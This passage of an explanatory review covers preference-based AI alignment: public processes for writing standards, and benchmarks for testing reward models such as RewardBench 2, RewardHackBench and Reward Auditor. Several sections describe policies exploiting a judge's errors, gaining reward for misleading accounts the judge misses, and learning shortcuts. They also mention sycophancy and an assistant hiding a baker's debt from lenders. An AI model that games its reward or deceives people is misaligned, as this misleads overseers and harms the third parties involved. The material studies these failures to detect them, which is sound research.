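The people who design a public process influence its result before anyone votes. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. Those people may still be affected by AI, for instance when a bank uses it to assess their loan applications. A sample of one country's adults also leaves out users in other countries.

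Organisers also decide which suggestions count. Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model could not report anything. An assistant that can send emails could report a crime, so whether it should is now a serious moral question.

AI companies were involved in all three projects. Anthropic staff helped run the public constitution, Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, and OpenAI funded the first moral graph, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Their involvement doesn't invalidate the results, but public input constrains a company only if the company has to act on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems. Creating such bodies would require political change as well as better software.

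Existing roles and institutions can also be unjust. If loan brokers usually hid their fees in small print, an assistant trained to act like a typical broker would do the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rule this out by requiring standards that nobody affected could reasonably reject, but people may disagree about what is reasonable. Edelman and colleagues add that institutions can make some goals hard to express. When politicians judge schools by test scores, voters debate how to raise the scores instead of proposing other goals, such as educating creative citizens.

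Defenders of public standards can reply that preferences reflect the same injustices, since people adapt their wishes to what they can get. A published standard at least gives critics something specific to challenge. This is a good reason to prefer an open process to a hidden one, but an open process can still produce an unjust standard.

### From an agreed standard to a trained system

Developers still have to train a model to follow the agreed standard. Huang and colleagues reworded each public statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They left the model to handle conflicts between principles and acknowledged that resolving these would need much more human input. Klingefjord and colleagues left the training method for future work, although they showed how GPT-4 could pick relevant value cards during a conversation.

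Policies usually learn such a standard, like other written principles, from a judge's scores, and can exploit the judge's mistakes. If the standard requires honesty towards lenders, training should stop the assistant from hiding the baker's debt in ways the judge can detect, but may still reward misleading accounts that the judge misses.

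## How are these methods tested, and what do the tests miss?

Developers want to find a judge's mistakes before a policy learns to exploit them. The standard test of a reward model uses pairs of answers that were not in its training data, each pair labeled with the answer people preferred. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Scoring a few thousand pairs takes far less compute than a training run, so developers rely on accuracy to choose between reward models.

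Disagreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes two summaries that got 11 votes each, and another pair for which the vote was unanimous. If a test set keeps one rater's label for each pair, a reward model can do no better than chance on pairs like the first. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, a rate that different patterns of disagreement could produce. If opinion split 84 to 16 on every pair, a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater 84% of the time. If raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be about 73%. A score of 72% could therefore be close to the best possible or well below it.

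*Diverging Preferences* (2024) adds a second test, which checks whether a reward model scores two responses closer together when raters disagree about which is better. A model that gives one response a much higher score in these cases would do badly on this test even if its accuracy was high.

### How RewardBench 2 works

Another way to deal with disagreement is to test reward models on answers that are right or wrong. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, took this approach with 1,865 requests. About 70% came from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. For most requests, the reward model scores four answers and gets credit only if the single correct one comes top, so guessing earns 25%. These are the six parts of the test, with the results of the reward model that had the highest overall score in the study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B:

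| Part | Requests | What the correct answer does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that the assistant shouldn't fulfil | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
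| Ties | 102 | Is one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

A typical request in the last part is to name a colour of the rainbow. Every correct colour should score higher than every wrong answer. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct colours. Otherwise, training might do more to make the policy always say "red" than to stop it making mistakes.

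The overall score, 84.1, is a plain average of the six parts, so each request about ties counts almost five times as much as one about focus. Scores also depend on the number of wrong answers per request. A reward model that ranks the right answer above a single wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above three wrong ones about 73% of the time if its errors were independent. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) split RewardBench 2 into pairs and left out the ties. The chat version of GPT-5 scored 93.4% on these pairs, but it might not beat 84.1 on the original test. Researchers still use the benchmark, as in *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026).

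### Does a high score lead to a better policy?

Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 usually choose better answers in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from one fixed language model, on tasks that included maths, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

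The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models, each time starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as a DPO-trained version, which averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Their developers had built them from a different starting model than the policy's or trained them on different kinds of request. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

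This may be partly because choosing among 16 answers moves a policy only about 1.8 nats from where it began. Reinforcement learning can move it further, and the reward model then has to score answers unlike those in the test. The result also depends on the starting policy, as Lamparth and colleagues proved for repairs to reward models, and a fixed test set leaves that policy out.

In an earlier study, real users judged the models that training produced. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to label preferred and rejected answers, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each set of labels. They then collected 12,190 votes on the trained models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best model gained 38 points on the site's rating scale, enough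 to beat the original in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine finished slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. All nine reward models were popular and did well on the first version of RewardBench, but within this group, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse models.

Frick and colleagues used the experiment to validate their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines 16,038 human votes with 2,555 questions that have checkable answers. Accuracy on the human votes best predicted the trained models' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.80, for accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories, perhaps because training can exploit any weak area. With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers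 selected this measure from many. The experiment also used DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tested that case. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning with 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also calculated what a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model:

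regret = 100 × (best gain − gain with the chosen reward model) / best gain.

If the best reward model raised the true reward by 0.4 and the most accurate one raised it by 0.3, the regret would be 25%.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do no harm in training and others even help. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the push that training gives an answer is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

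Suppose the baker's assistant gives a vague reply 60% of the time, a gushing one 35% and a candid one 5%, and the replies' true qualities are 0.5, 0 and 1. The average quality is 0.35. The push is 0.09 for the vague reply and 0.03 for the candid one, so the policy first settles on the vague reply and may stay there for a long time. If a reward model wrongly scores the vague reply 0, the average drops to 0.05, the push for the vague reply becomes −0.03, and the push for the candid reply rises to about 0.05. The mistake makes the reward model less accurate but helps the policy learn the candid reply faster.

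Shang and colleagues also prove that errors about very rare answers have little effect. But the answers have to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so in a long training run the proof gives little protection against overoptimisation, in which training makes a rare, overrated answer common.

The researchers then excluded errors in which the rejected answer scored below the policy's average, since training seldom favours such answers. The adjusted measure usually predicted results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations were still weak. Testing reward models on examples from the policy's own training set predicted results markedly better than testing them on RewardBench 2.

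### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that a presentation went terribly and gets two replies, one comforting and one clinical. A judge correctly picks the comforting one, but says it did so because the reply has a bulleted list. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

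The researchers compared two judges that write out their reasons, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. Their accuracies on the pairs from RewardBench 2 were 88.5% and 87.9%. The researchers then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. When RRM-32B's verdict was correct, its reasons missed the real difference between the answers 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

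Across three benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and the trained policies' performance was 0.22 to 0.38. When Lai and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also right, the correlation rose to 0.92 to 0.96. But the comparison covered only a handful of judges, including some the researchers had trained to give better reasons. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. Ordinary reward models give no reasons, so this test can't assess them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the relationship between accuracy and policy performance "remains poorly understood".

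### Tests for particular failures

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, questions whether general benchmarks are useful, because a reward model reflects the policies of the organisation that built it. For example, a children's tutor and a legal assistant should decline different requests. Specialised scoring models can also beat general ones at the task they were built for. On difficult English-to-Chinese translations, a three-year-old model with 550 million parameters picked the better version 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, though GPT-4o did much better on Chinese-to-English translations.

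Several newer tests each focus on one weakness. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles and then four requests, each suited to one of the answers. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition suits a terse, formal answer, while a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop suits a longer, casual one. The best of 24 reward models got 69.97% of pairs right and picked the right answer out of four 49.27% of the time.

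Zhou and Li also paraphrased each request twice and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same. A reward model that is wrong in the same way every time would pass this check, so the check is useful only alongside accuracy. The preferences in RMGAP mostly concern style, and the requests make them clear. A good score therefore shows that a reward model can follow a stated wish, but not that it can recognise an unstated one or deal fairly with people who disagree.

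Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to test more personal wishes in *Personalized RewardBench*, using 2,830 questions from a dataset that lists what each user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge with the highest accuracy on any of the three topics, at 75.94%.

In the main test, the judges received no information about the user, so this figure doesn't measure how well they personalise. They may have beaten chance partly because the rejected answers were also slightly worse in general. Human raters scored the rejected answers 4.30 to 4.72 out of 5 on average for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the preferred answers 4.89 to 4.99. Accuracy fell when the researchers added the user's past questions, but recovered when another model first turned those questions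 into a list of likely wishes.

Across six reward models, scores on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a rank correlation with later performance of 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size could easily arise by chance with so few models, and they don't support the paper's strong claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

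RewardHackBench, from *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), tests reward models for known shortcuts. It contains 1,203 pairs of sound and faulty answers covering 13 patterns, such as invented authority, missing steps in an argument and polished writing that hides a mistake. For 784 of the pairs, two lawyers prepared sound answers to professional questions, and GPT-5 mini created the faulty versions by adding one fault to each answer while keeping its length and structure. A reward model therefore can't get these pairs right just by favouring longer or shorter answers.

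Eight reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but there were severe weaknesses on some faults. When the flawed answer had necessary caveats removed, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the sound answer only 21.4% of the time. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. The benchmark covers only faults that its designers listed in advance, so a policy may still find others. Similarly, none of OpenAI's checks before launching the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy.

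Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, made ten kinds of change that shouldn't affect which answer is better. They added typing errors or a random username to requests, for example, and replaced words in the answers with synonyms or translated them. They then measured the change in confidence, meaning the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the preferred answer. If it drops from 80% to 60%, the verdict is still right and accuracy stays the same, but the reward model has become less reliable. The size of the effect is

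average fall in confidence / standard deviation of the falls.

On chat requests, translating the answers caused a statistically significant fall in 22 of 26 reward models. One of these was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scorer in the RewardBench 2 study. Six of the ten changes significantly reduced that model's confidence.

Zang and colleagues also trained two policies with each of ten reward models, one normally and one with such changes added during training. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881. They chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which tends to produce a stronger correlation than random selection would. The comparison measures how well training withstands these changes, not how good the resulting policies are overall.

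### What would count as success for the other methods?

Hindsight feedback is meant to produce good outcomes, so researchers can measure how much people benefited and how often they regretted their choices. In the shopping experiment, two chatbots with nearly equal immediate ratings differed greatly on these measures. But someone has to define benefit, which is much easier for a television with a required feature than for a career. Regret is easier to record, but people may not regret a bad choice if they never learn of a better one, like the customer who never saw the cheaper dishwasher.

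Researchers can test methods that infer goals from behaviour by choosing a reward, simulating a person who pursues it, and checking whether the method recovers it. They know the true reward, so they can measure the error exactly, but they still have to decide which errors matter. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A method that returns 11, 12 and 13 has an average squared error of 100 but ranks the actions perfectly. One that returns 2, 2.1 and 1.9 has an error of only 0.74 but ranks the best action last. Some measures therefore ignore changes that leave the ranking of policies intact, although Shang and colleagues show that these changes can slow training.

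Recovering a known reward doesn't show that the simulated person behaves like a real one. If researchers use the noisy-rationality formula both to generate behaviour and to infer goals from it, the test leaves out one of the main sources of error, the mismatch between the formula and how people really behave. Tests with real people, such as the 16 who built houses with AssistanceZero, are a useful check for that mismatch.

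Developers who use written principles can check whether different judges reach the same verdicts. Disagreement shows that the text is unclear or that at least one judge has misapplied it. Agreement is less informative because judges can make the same mistake. For example, when Gehrmann had language models judge whether news articles supported summaries of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time, more often than human raters did (73%). Yet both did worse than a model trained for that task. Even correct verdicts don't show that the principle itself is good.

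Tests of a rule for combining conflicting views need to report results separately for each group. Suppose a reward model predicts the choices of a 90% majority with 80% accuracy and those of a 10% minority with 40% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 76%, even though it does worse than chance for the minority. Researchers can separate the results only if they have recorded who belongs to which group. Even equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal benefit, because one group may care much more about the answers than another.

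Public processes also need people to accept their results. Most participants approved of the moral graph, but they hadn't seen a system trained on it, and people outside the process might have disagreed. A stronger test would let participants and outsiders use the trained system and judge whether it follows the agreed standard.

The reward model benchmarks all compare scores with fixed labels, so they can't detect changes in people's preferences. Detecting these changes requires questioning the same people more than once and comparing them with a control group, as Shi and colleagues did in their 28-day experiment with ChatGPT. Such an experiment can show that a system changed what people want, but not whether the change was good for them.

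### Can one test compare all the methods?

Some experiments compare a method with ordinary preference training. Liang and colleagues compared hindsight feedback with immediate feedback, *PRISM-X* compared personalised training with training on everyone's ratings, and Gaebler and colleagues compared a rubric with standard reward models on biased data. Their results can't be combined into one ranking because the tasks, models and measures of success all differed.

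A broader comparison would be difficult in practice because the methods need different inputs, and it is unclear how many preference comparisons are equivalent to one constitution or one public consultation. Some tasks also suit only certain methods, which is why the Minecraft experiment left out RLHF.

Agreeing on what counts as winning is even harder. If several assistants answered the baker's request for accounts that hide a debt, one that produced the accounts would win on her ratings, while one that refused would win on a principle against deceiving lenders, and probably on the approval of a panel that included lenders. Researchers could start every method from the same model, use the same requests and report all of these measures, but the results wouldn't show which measure should decide the winner. The following table matches the tests to the six kinds of failure.

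| Failure | Tests that can reveal it | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement error | RewardBench 2, where correct answers don't depend on what raters liked; benefit measured after the outcome | Bad advice that nobody can check |
| Modelling error | Accuracy on held-out pairs; RMGAP; Reward Auditor; recovery of a known reward | Errors on answers unlike those in the test |
| Overoptimisation | Independent tests of the trained policy; RewardHackBench, for known shortcuts | Shortcuts that nobody has thought to measure |
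| Aggregation error | Separate results for each group; Personalized RewardBench, to a limited extent | Groups that nobody recorded; how strongly people care |
| Preference change | Repeated questions to the same people, with a control group | Whether the change was good |
| Wrong target | Checks against a written standard; approval by the people affected | Whether the standard itself is right |
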